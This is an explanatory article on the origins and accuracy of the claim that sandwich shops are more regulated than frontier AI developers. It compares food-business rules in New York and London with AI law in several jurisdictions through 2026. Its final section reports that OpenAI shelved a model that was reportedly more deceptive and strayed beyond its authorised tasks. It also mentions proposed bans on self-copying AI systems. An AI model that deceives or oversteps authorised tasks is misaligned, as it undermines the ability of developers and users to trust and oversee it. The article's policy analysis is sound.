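# The claim that sandwich shops are more regulated than AI companies

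## Who first compared AI rules with sandwich rules, and what did they say?

Since 2023 several well-known critics of the AI industry have said that selling a sandwich is more regulated than building the most powerful AI systems. Their complaint is about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best-known wording is Stuart Russell's: "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." Connor Leahy made the comparison on television on 2 May 2023, twelve weeks before Russell is first known to have made it, although Russell usually gets the credit for the idea.

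Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Leahy is a German-American AI researcher who founded EleutherAI, an online community for people working on large language models, and then co-founded Conjecture, a company that works on keeping AI systems under control (Clearer Thinking, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, 2023). He has since become US director of the campaign group ControlAI (Modern CTO Podcast, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence*). Max Tegmark, who took up the comparison later, is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe from powerful technologies.

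### Leahy on *Amanpour*, May 2023

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tegmark (2023) told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* that more than 30,000 people had signed by the autumn. The laboratories carried on. In early May 2023, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and now wanted to warn people about where that work was heading.

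On 2 May, the interview programme *Amanpour and Company* led with Hinton's departure and brought in Leahy to explain it. Christiane Amanpour asked whether AI research could follow the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that governments run jointly. Leahy said that he would love that for research on superintelligence, a system that would outdo people at every kind of task. He worried about large companies' attempts to build one, but said that many small applications of AI posed no significant risk. According to PBS's (2023) transcript, he said that "there's currently more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public" than on private companies building "potentially god-like intelligence".

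Leahy then listed what was missing: regulatory oversight, audits and licensing. Anyone who could raise a billion dollars and get hold of a big supercomputer could do cutting-edge work and release it on the internet, he said, "and no one can stop them". His version is easier to check than most later ones because it names particular kinds of rule. His claim that "there is nothing" is also sweeping, and the next guest, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, did not agree that AI was entirely lawless.

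Leahy's remark is the earliest use found so far, but there may be earlier ones, because the joke is easy to invent and its form was familiar long before anyone applied it to AI. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, complained that safety rules protected Americans from dangerous toasters but not from dangerous mortgages. Leahy does not seem to have treated the sandwich comparison as a slogan at first. In his conversation with Clearer Thinking that June, he argued at length that governments should step in and stop the race to build ever stronger systems, but he did not mention sandwiches. He used the comparison of a drunk driver whose keys somebody ought to take away.

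### Russell's three versions

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) answered some commentators who held that AI was impossible to regulate, or that it was already too late. He listed risky technologies that governments had regulated with reasonable success: "nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, and sandwiches." Food safety experts had assured him, he wrote, that there were "far more regulations pertaining to sandwiches" than to AI systems. He said the sandwich rules covered ingredients, preparation, hygiene, storage and labelling.

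In July, Russell gave a loose basis for the claim, the food safety experts, which his later versions leave out. He did not mention Leahy and may never have heard the broadcast.

Russell also wrote that in all the areas on his list, the provider has to show that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone can deploy or sell it. This principle goes further than the claim in the parenthesis. A country could have hundreds of rules about sandwiches without any official approving a particular sandwich for sale, so a senator who accepted the count of rules did not have to accept the principle.

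Later in the same testimony, Russell used food businesses to make a different point, that an industry can be subject to a good deal of licensing and still attract newcomers. He wanted the government to license AI providers and register their systems, and he expected the objection that this would be a burden. He replied that restaurants need about ten forms of permit to open, plus government-mandated training for every employee, yet about 50,000 new ones open in the United States every year. Most people who repeat the sandwich line leave this argument out, though it is arguably the more useful one because it addresses the burden of regulation as well as the lack of it.

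The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, put the testimony on its website on 11 September. The next day Russell spoke at CogX, a technology festival in London. Taylor (2023) reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* that Russell asked the audience whether they would like to board a plane that nobody had tested, then said, "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems." He blamed technology companies for telling governments for decades that regulation stifles innovation. He proposed red lines, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. A system that crossed one would come off the market at once, and its developer would pay a fine of 10% of annual revenue.

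At CogX in 2023, Russell made an exception for China. He pointed out that it had already introduced rules for generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, while the United States and the United Kingdom had "no red lines whatsoever". People who quote him rarely include this exception.

The version about shops and companies followed six weeks later. On 24 October a group of scientists that included Hinton and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman published a letter ahead of the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain. They wanted companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and the law to make companies liable for harms from their frontier systems that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Mukherjee (2023) noted in the Reuters story *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries* that some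 companies objected to compliance costs and liability. Russell called the argument that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous", and finished with the sentence about sandwich shops.

In his statement the same day to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that US senators held on AI policy, Tegmark compared AI with aircraft and medicines. He did not use the sandwich line, though it would have suited his argument. He argued that the aviation and drug industries had prospered under the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Congress had set up. He also warned that weak oversight of nuclear power had helped cause the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, after which the United States authorized no new plants for more than thirty years. He asked for independent audits and licences before companies could deploy highly capable systems. Some accounts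 place Tegmark among the early users of the sandwich line, but no dated example of him using it in 2023 or 2024 has been found.

Russell repeated his sentence word for word on 20 May 2024, commenting on a paper in *Science* by 25 researchers that was published the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. This time he set it against "voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the University of Oxford press release that carried his comment, also compares two agencies' annual budgets. The US AI Safety Institute, the government body that was meant to study the risks of advanced AI, had $10 million, and the FDA had $6.7 billion. These figures are firmer evidence than the sentence about sandwich shops, but the ratio of 670 to 1 overstates the gap because the FDA oversees drugs and medical devices as well as food.

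Russell probably got the credit because his version was repeated. Leahy said his once, in the middle of a long answer. Russell's is short and makes sense on its own. A news agency distributed it, and a university press office sent it out again seven months later under the name of Russell, one of the most senior people in the field.

### From sandwiches to nail salons and milk

Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, brought the comparison to a much larger audience in a TED talk on 8 April 2025. He had been quoted in the October 2023 Reuters story, so he may well have known Russell's wording. Video Highlight's *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* paraphrases him as saying that a sandwich has more regulation than AI. He was discussing the commercial pressure to build AI agents, systems that plan and act without a person directing each step, which could replace human workers. He worried that neither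 the science nor the rules were ready for them. He mainly proposed a technical solution, a "Scientist AI" that would make reliable predictions without pursuing goals and could act as a check on agents that do.

Tegmark's earliest dated uses of the comparison are from December 2025, when he described AI companies as "less regulated than restaurants" and AI as "less regulated than sandwiches", using a sandwich shop in Times Square as his example. He has also defended the comparison in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, and he repeated it in a video for *The Economist* in June 2026. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, makes the comparison with a nail salon instead. Bannon and Bengio have little else in common politically, but the comparison seems to work equally well for both of their audiences.

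By the autumn of 2026, the comparison was also coming from within the industry. Microsoft's president was in the news on 12 October for saying that AI is less regulated than a carton of milk (Dent, 2026, *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*). Three years earlier, Russell had made a similar comparison with sandwich shops to mock companies that complained about regulation.

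### What changed between the versions

People tend to treat all these remarks as one claim. They are several, and some are much easier to defend than others.

The versions differ in what they compare AI with. Leahy spoke of *selling* a sandwich, which is an activity. Russell spoke in July and September of sandwiches, a product, and in October of sandwich shops, a kind of business. A shop must also comply with many rules unrelated to food, such as those on fire exits, wages and shop signs, so moving from sandwiches to shops adds rules to the food side of the comparison. The nail salon comparison does not involve food, and the carton of milk is again a product.

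The AI side of the comparison also changed, in a way that makes the claim harder to defend. Leahy meant only private companies trying to build superintelligence, and he expressly left out most other uses of AI. Russell widened the comparison to AI systems in general and then to AI companies. But AI companies are also employers, taxpayers and tenants, so they are subject to a great many rules, few of them about AI. Tegmark has since turned the comparison back towards superintelligence, which is close to Leahy's original version and easier to defend.

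The claims also differ in strength. "More regulations" sounds like a count, while "more regulated" sounds like a judgement about how strict the rules are. One demanding rule, such as a ban on selling a product until an agency has tested it, can constrain a company more than fifty rules about labels and fridge temperatures. Leahy went further than both when he said that there was no oversight at all, which a single binding rule would disprove. Tegmark's later claim that AI is "the only industry" in this position is even easier to disprove, because it depends on every other industry as well as on AI, and one other powerful technology with equally light regulation would be enough to refute it.

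When Leahy and Russell first made the comparison, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act and the US Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. A claim that was fair in London or Washington in 2023 may therefore be wrong in Brussels in 2026.

### Six tests of "more regulated"

Asking what the law can make each business do is more informative than counting rules. Only binding rules matter for this purpose, meaning legal requirements that an authority or a court can enforce. A voluntary safety commitment does not qualify, because a company can drop it without breaking any law. This distinction was already at issue in July 2023, when major AI companies agreed to safety promises that the Biden administration had brokered. Four days later, Russell pointed out to the Senate that the companies had promised only to "give significant attention" to several kinds of unacceptable behaviour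 by AI systems.

Six tests cover most of what people seem to have in mind when they make the comparison.

1. Permission to start. Does the business need a permit, meaning official permission to operate at a given place, which an authority can refuse or withdraw? Leahy's "no licensing processes" and Russell's ten restaurant permits both belong here.
2. Product check before sale. Must an authority agree before the business may sell or publish a product? This is approval before release, the system that governs new medicines, and it is what Russell's untested plane brings to mind.
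3. Inspection. Can officials examine the premises, the records or the product without waiting for somebody to get hurt? Leahy's complaint about the absence of audits falls under this test.
4. Power to stop. Can an authority close the business or take the product off the market, and do it quickly? Leahy said that nobody could stop a release, and Russell's red lines would have created such a power.
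5. Duty to disclose. Must the business tell the public or a regulator what is in its product and what has gone wrong with it? A food label is one example. For AI the equivalent is a transparency law, which makes a company publish or report its safety practices and incidents but does not require anyone to approve the product.
6. Liability. Must the business pay for harm after it has happened, usually once a court has decided the case? The scientists' letter of October 2023 asked for this, and of the six it is the only test that depends mainly on courts and injured people, with no inspector or licensing office involved.

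## What rules must a sandwich shop follow?

A small sandwich shop in Times Square, the setting of Tegmark's example, would need the same permit as a nightclub or a soup kitchen. New York City treats any place that provides food to people as a food service establishment, even if the food is free or eaten elsewhere. A London council would require much less of the same shop before it opened.

### The New York permit

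The permit costs $280, plus $25 if the shop makes frozen desserts, according to NYC Business' *Food Service Establishment Permit*, the city's instructions to owners. It lasts about a year, and owners must pay any health code fines before they renew it.

Applicants must show a certificate that lets them collect sales tax, proof of workers' compensation and disability insurance, and either a food protection certificate or proof that somebody has signed up for the course. They also need a certificate of occupancy, which confirms that the building is fit for its intended use.

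The food protection course takes five mornings or afternoons in a classroom. Owners can also study online and then take the exam in person. A supervisor who has passed must be on duty whenever the shop is operating. Russell mentioned training for every employee to the Senate, which is close to the rule in California, where he works. New York City requires only the supervisor to have a certificate and encourages other staff to get one.

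### Must an inspector see the kitchen first?

A sandwich shop in New York City can start selling before an inspector has checked its kitchen, although Tegmark says the inspection has to come first. Owners may open 22 days after they apply for a permit, even if no inspector has visited and the permit has not arrived. The health department makes its unannounced "pre-permit" inspection after the shop has opened. Owners who want to open sooner must phone the department to arrange an inspection first.

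Tegmark described a real American rule, but the city he chose does not have it. The rule does apply a few miles north, where Westchester County Department of Health's *Notice to Applicants* warns that any food service operating before its inspection faces closure and fines. Owners there also need the department to approve their plans before they build or alter a kitchen. At the other end of the state, the Erie County Department of Health treats a satisfactory inspection as approval to operate and issues the permit within three business days.

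His mistake matters less than it seems, because New York City can still refuse the permit after the visit. The city will not issue one to a shop that has, for example, no hand-washing sink near where staff prepare food, and a shop that is already open must fix such a problem immediately. If the owners have renovated, building inspectors may well have seen the premises before the shop opens. But a shop in Times Square can legally sell sandwiches from a kitchen that no health inspector has seen.

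### Points, grades and closure

After that, the shop can expect at least one unannounced inspection a year, whenever it is open or staff are receiving or preparing food. The NYC Health Department's *What to Expect When You're Inspected* (2016) explains that each violation earns points according to its type, its extent and the risk to the public, so a lower score is better. A missing fridge thermometer is a "general" violation, while failing to cook food to the required temperature is a "critical" one, which earns more points. Having one contaminated food item is the mildest level of a contamination violation, and having four or more is a much worse level.

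A score of 0 to 13 earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. Failing to correct an immediate health hazard while the inspector is there usually adds 28 points, enough for a C on its own. A shop that misses an A gets a second inspection before it must post a grade. If it misses again, it may display a "Grade Pending" card until a hearing settles the grade. The card must hang within five feet of the entrance, where passersby can easily see it, and the department posts the details of each inspection online. In 2016, fines ran from $200 to $2,000 per violation and could be higher for repeat offences.

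Owners can pay for a practice inspection. The NYC Health Department's 2014 sheet, *Pre-Permit and Optional Consultative Inspections for Food Service Establishments*, lists the price as $100 before the first graded inspection and $400 after it. The inspector gives advice and issues no fines, but the department may still close the shop if staff cannot remove a serious hazard immediately.

The department can order a shop to close in these circumstances:

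- An inspector finds a public health hazard that staff cannot correct before the inspection ends.
- The shop is operating without a valid permit. (Owners using the 22-day rule are an exception.)
- The shop scores 28 or more points on three inspections in a row.

The inspector has to contact a supervisor, who decides whether to close the shop. A closed shop must stop all operations and post closure signs in the window or on the door. To reopen, the owners state in writing that they have corrected the violations, and an inspector normally checks the premises while the shop is still closed to the public. If the violations continue, the department can seek a hearing to suspend or permanently revoke the permit.

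### How the FDA's Food Code becomes binding

State and local governments, not the federal government, enforce these rules. The FDA publishes a model Food Code, which covers matters such as cooking temperatures and hand-washing, but it has no legal force until a state or local authority adopts it. The authority can change the text when adopting it, and its own inspectors, or those of a county or city, enforce the resulting rules. According to the website Food Safety Focus, every state has adopted some version of the code.

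New York City's Health Code differs in some details from the FDA's model code. For example, the city requires shops to keep hot food at 140°F or above, while the FDA's model sets the minimum at 135°F. Little of the FDA's budget pays for sandwich shop inspections, because most inspectors work for states, counties and cities.

### Counting the steps and the fees

*Barriers to Business* (Meleta and Montgomery, 2022) has the best count of the requirements for opening a restaurant, covering 20 US cities. Meleta and Montgomery work for the Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm that campaigns for fewer rules on small businesses and so has an interest in a high count. But they publish their assumptions and list their sources for each city, and the count is detailed enough to be useful.

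Meleta and Montgomery imagined two friends who form a limited liability company to open a pizzeria with 40 seats and eight employees. The friends spend $180,000 renovating a space where an earlier restaurant had failed. Meleta and Montgomery then went through each city's procedures and counted every separate task, such as filing a form or attending a meeting. Booking an inspection and undergoing it counted as two steps.

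In New York City, the friends would need 52 steps, 20 forms and 11 in-person activities. They would deal with eight agencies and pay eight fees totaling $2,882. New York is cheaper than most of the cities, which averaged about 61 steps and more than $5,300 in fees. The number of steps ranged from 35 in St. Louis to 92 in Boston, and fees ranged from $1,346 in Raleigh to $22,648 in San Francisco.

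These figures support Russell's rough claim that a restaurant needs about ten permits. They do not show that food is especially heavily regulated, because the count includes company registration, tax registration, and permits for building work, plumbing, wiring and signs. Opening a barbershop in New York City takes 56 steps, four more than opening the pizzeria. A bookshop pays $3,385 in fees, more than the pizzeria, mainly because Meleta and Montgomery assumed it needed special zoning approval. The pizzeria's $280 health permit is only about a tenth of its fees.

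A small takeaway that moved into a working kitchen would need fewer steps than the pizzeria, since much of the pizzeria's burden comes from the renovation. But the study counts only what owners must do to open, so it leaves out most of the rules that apply afterwards, including those on wages, fire safety and access for disabled customers. A sandwich shop must follow all of these, but so must many businesses that don't handle food. The rules specific to food businesses cover the health permit, the supervisor's training, hygiene standards and inspections.

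### London: registration without permission

In London, where Leahy ran his company and Russell spoke at CogX, the same two people would have to register with the local council at least 28 days before they start trading, but they would not need a food permit. They would register through the Food Standards Agency's *Register a Food Business* service. In the London borough of Hillingdon, registration is free and the council cannot refuse it, according to the council's *Starting a food business*. The duty to register covers restaurants, takeaways, and newsagents and chemists that sell food.

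Councils elsewhere in England apply the same national rules. East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Register your business* says that owners may trade after the 28 days even if they have not spoken to an officer. Rugby Borough Council's *How to register your food business* says that owners need not wait for an inspection, as long as they can produce food safely.

The council cannot refuse a registration, so registering is closer to giving compulsory notice that the shop exists than to getting permission to open. Huntingdonshire District Council explains that registration is meant to give officers an up-to-date list of premises to visit. Blaby District Council's *Register a Food Business* says that food businesses do not need a licence, but that anyone who runs one without registering may face a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

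Some producers of meat, dairy, fish and egg products need approval, but a shop that makes sandwiches for its own customers normally does not. A shop needs a licence to sell alcohol, or to sell hot food after 11 p.m.

### Hazard controls, ratings and closure in London

Once the London shop is open, food hygiene law that Britain kept after leaving the European Union requires it to have a written procedure for controlling its risks, based on HACCP, short for "hazard analysis and critical control points". The owners work out what could go wrong, decide where they can prevent it, set limits, check that those limits are met and keep records to show it. For a chicken sandwich, one hazard is bacteria growing in the filling. The owners control this by keeping the filling in a fridge, where the legal limit in England is 8°C, and the record may be just a daily note of the temperature. Small shops can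 use a ready-made pack from the Food Standards Agency.

Nobody has to approve this paperwork before the shop opens. Council officers check it when they inspect the premises and the way staff handle food, and they then give the shop a hygiene rating from 0 to 5. How often they return depends on the type of business and its record, so a yearly visit is not guaranteed as it is in New York. The ratings are online, but a shop in England does not have to display its own, even if it is low. A New York shop with a C must display either the C or a "Grade Pending" card.

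Officers can close a shop immediately if it poses an imminent risk to health. They must apply to a magistrates' court within three days to keep it closed, and the council may owe compensation if the court decides the closure was unjustified.

### The law that followed a baguette

Britain introduced its strictest rule about sandwiches in response to the death of Natasha Ednan-Laperouse, a 15-year-old who was allergic to sesame. In July 2016 she bought an artichoke, olive and tapenade baguette from a Pret a Manger at Heathrow Airport. The dough contained sesame, which was not listed on the wrapper. She collapsed on her flight to Nice and died later that day.

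The missing label was legal because only factories had to list ingredients on the sandwiches they packed. A shop that made and wrapped its own could tell customers about allergens in other ways, such as a sign inviting them to ask. Her parents campaigned to end the exception, and Natasha's Law took effect in October 2021. A shop that wraps a sandwich before a customer chooses it must now label it with the sandwich's name and a full list of ingredients, emphasising any of 14 allergens, including sesame, milk and nuts. A shop that makes a sandwich to order must still provide allergen information but does not need to print a label.

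This is a good example of the labelling rules Russell had in mind. The law requires the shop to disclose what is in the sandwich, but the shop can still put sesame in the dough and doesn't have to show anyone the recipe before selling the sandwich.

### The shop's results on the six tests

No authority in either city approves individual sandwich recipes. Owners can invent a sandwich in the morning and sell it at lunchtime if they follow the general rules on ingredients, hygiene and labelling. The nearest exception is in New York, where the NYC Health Department's *Food Service Operators* lists the review and approval of HACCP plans among the department's services. Shops need such a plan for riskier methods such as vacuum packing, but the approval covers the process, not the recipe. Some ingredients are also checked before they reach the shop, for example by federal inspectors in American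 meat plants. But neither city applies Russell's principle of proof before sale to sandwiches.

The shop is also liable if its food makes somebody ill. In both cities, a customer can sue over contaminated food without proving that the shop was careless, although it may be hard to prove which meal caused the illness. The insurance that New York requires with the permit application covers the shop's workers, not its customers.

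The New York shop is subject to five of the six kinds of control, and the London shop to four.

| Test | New York City | London |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Yes. The city can refuse or revoke the permit, but the shop may open after 22 days while it waits. | No. The owners must register, and the council cannot refuse. |
| Product check before sale | No. | No. |
| Inspection | Yes, unannounced and at least once a year. | Yes, at intervals that depend on the type of business and its record. |
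| Power to stop | Yes. The health department can close the shop during an inspection. | Yes. Officers can close it at once, but must go to court within three days. |
| Duty to disclose | Yes. The shop must post its grade or a "Grade Pending" card. | Yes. The shop must give allergen information and put full ingredients on sandwiches it wraps in advance. It need not display its hygiene rating. |
| Liability | Yes. | Yes. |

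## What rules must a frontier AI developer follow?

Leahy told viewers in May 2023 that nobody could stop a company from releasing a powerful AI system, which was nearly true in the United States but false in Italy. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom required a frontier AI developer to get a licence before training a model, or to show the model to an official before releasing it. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to obey the laws that apply to any company, and some of those laws were stronger than his remark suggests.

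### General law in 2023

A week before Leahy's broadcast, four US agencies published a joint statement reminding companies that existing law covered automated systems. One was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 it had made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition algorithms trained on its users' pictures. In July 2023 news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. The FTC can demand documents in such a case, but it starts an investigation because it suspects a breach, whereas New York health inspectors visit a sandwich shop every year whether or not they suspect one.

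Discrimination law also applied, but mostly to the employer that used AI to reject an applicant or the bank that used it to refuse a loan, and less directly to the company that had trained the underlying model.

Anyone harmed by a model could sue, but it was uncertain whether they would win. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023 after ChatGPT generated a false accusation that he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI two years later, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes. A customer poisoned by a sandwich can recover damages without proving that the seller was at fault, but that rule covers products, and it was unclear whether software counted as one.

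Britain had a similar mixture of rules. The Equality Act covered discrimination, and data protection law covered personal information in training data. The Information Commissioner could fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and could order it to stop using the data. In a March 2023 policy paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI, including safety and fairness, but proposed no new law to back them up.

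Italy's data protection authority used the same kind of law to get ChatGPT taken offline there. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because it saw no legal basis for using so much of it in training and no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data. It restored access on 28 April, four days before Leahy appeared on *Amanpour*. But the order concerned privacy, so the authority would have had no grounds to object to a much more dangerous system if its developer had obtained the data lawfully.

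### Promises in Washington, filings in Beijing

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and protect the models from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, report what their systems could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The FTC could act over a broken promise only if the company had also misled its customers.

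China went much further that summer with its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, four weeks before Russell made his exception for China at CogX. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Although this is formally a filing, in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public on 31 August, after receiving clearance.

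A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested. Many of the risks are political, such as undermining the socialist system, while others concern discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

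Officials can also inspect a service and make the provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. They can suspend a service for serious breaches, and the data protection law allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. China therefore in effect required approval before release, while the United States had a list of promises from developers, although the Chinese check mainly covered what a chatbot might say.

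### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created the first binding federal rule aimed at frontier AI developers. It applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model known at the time had needed. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

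A company above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which anyone who wilfully withholds required information can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The order did not give the department power to stop a release.

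On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Some testing continued by agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after their public release.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the old American threshold. The developer must notify the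 European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

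The developer must notify the authority but does not need its approval first, as with a sandwich shop in London. The Commission has had these powers for four months, while London's inspectors have decades of practice.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply with the act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but Meta must still meet the act's requirements.

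### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

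The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that group. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so the safety promises in it are no longer purely voluntary. The law doesn't give the state power to block a release.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it is not yet evidence against the claim that sandwich shops are more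 regulated.

Illinois has since joined them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Differences in scope may still matter if Congress tries to combine the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with the EU's approach, warns that disagreements over definitions have often held up legislation.

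### What Washington did in 2026

In 2026 the federal government moved toward checking models before release but did not make the checks a legal requirement. EY reports that on 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) announced voluntary agreements for early access to several leading developers' models. On 2 June Trump signed a more detailed executive order.

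Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. But the order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

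Then came another set of promises. On 29 September Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks for four layers of control:

- systems inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
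- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

A company that did all this would be under closer scrutiny than most sandwich shops, but the accord created no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

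It is less clear how voluntary the federal system still is. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated summary of other news reports, describes a mandatory duty from 9 October to report and fix security incidents. It identifies no penalty for ignoring the duty, which has no known legal basis and so can't be counted as a binding rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a better-informed weekly briefing on AI policy, suggests that a proposed law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, developers may in practice be waiting for the government's agreement, but nobody has pointed to a statute that requires them to.

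### Bills in Congress and the override that failed

Three pending bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. That act would put government testers inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three. A summary of its July version lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency powers to suspend a developer's work (Office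 of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

None of the three was law in early December. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Congress has not overridden the state laws either, despite several attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. A draft bill of June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI opposed that version but thought a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be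 an excellent first step. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Britain still has no AI law

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted countries to agree on international principles first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, but it relies on developers to give it access.

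General law has become somewhat stricter. Since April 2025, Britain's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers or treating them unfairly, without going to court first. Like the older laws, the stricter law covers how a company treats its customers and does not require an AI developer to show that its model is safe.

### Would any law have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

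OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

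No US federal law required that decision. In California, OpenAI could have faced a penalty for releasing the model if the release had violated its published framework. But the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, which may not include everything the failed tests measured. OpenAI can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its final text no longer contained the ban that might have applied.

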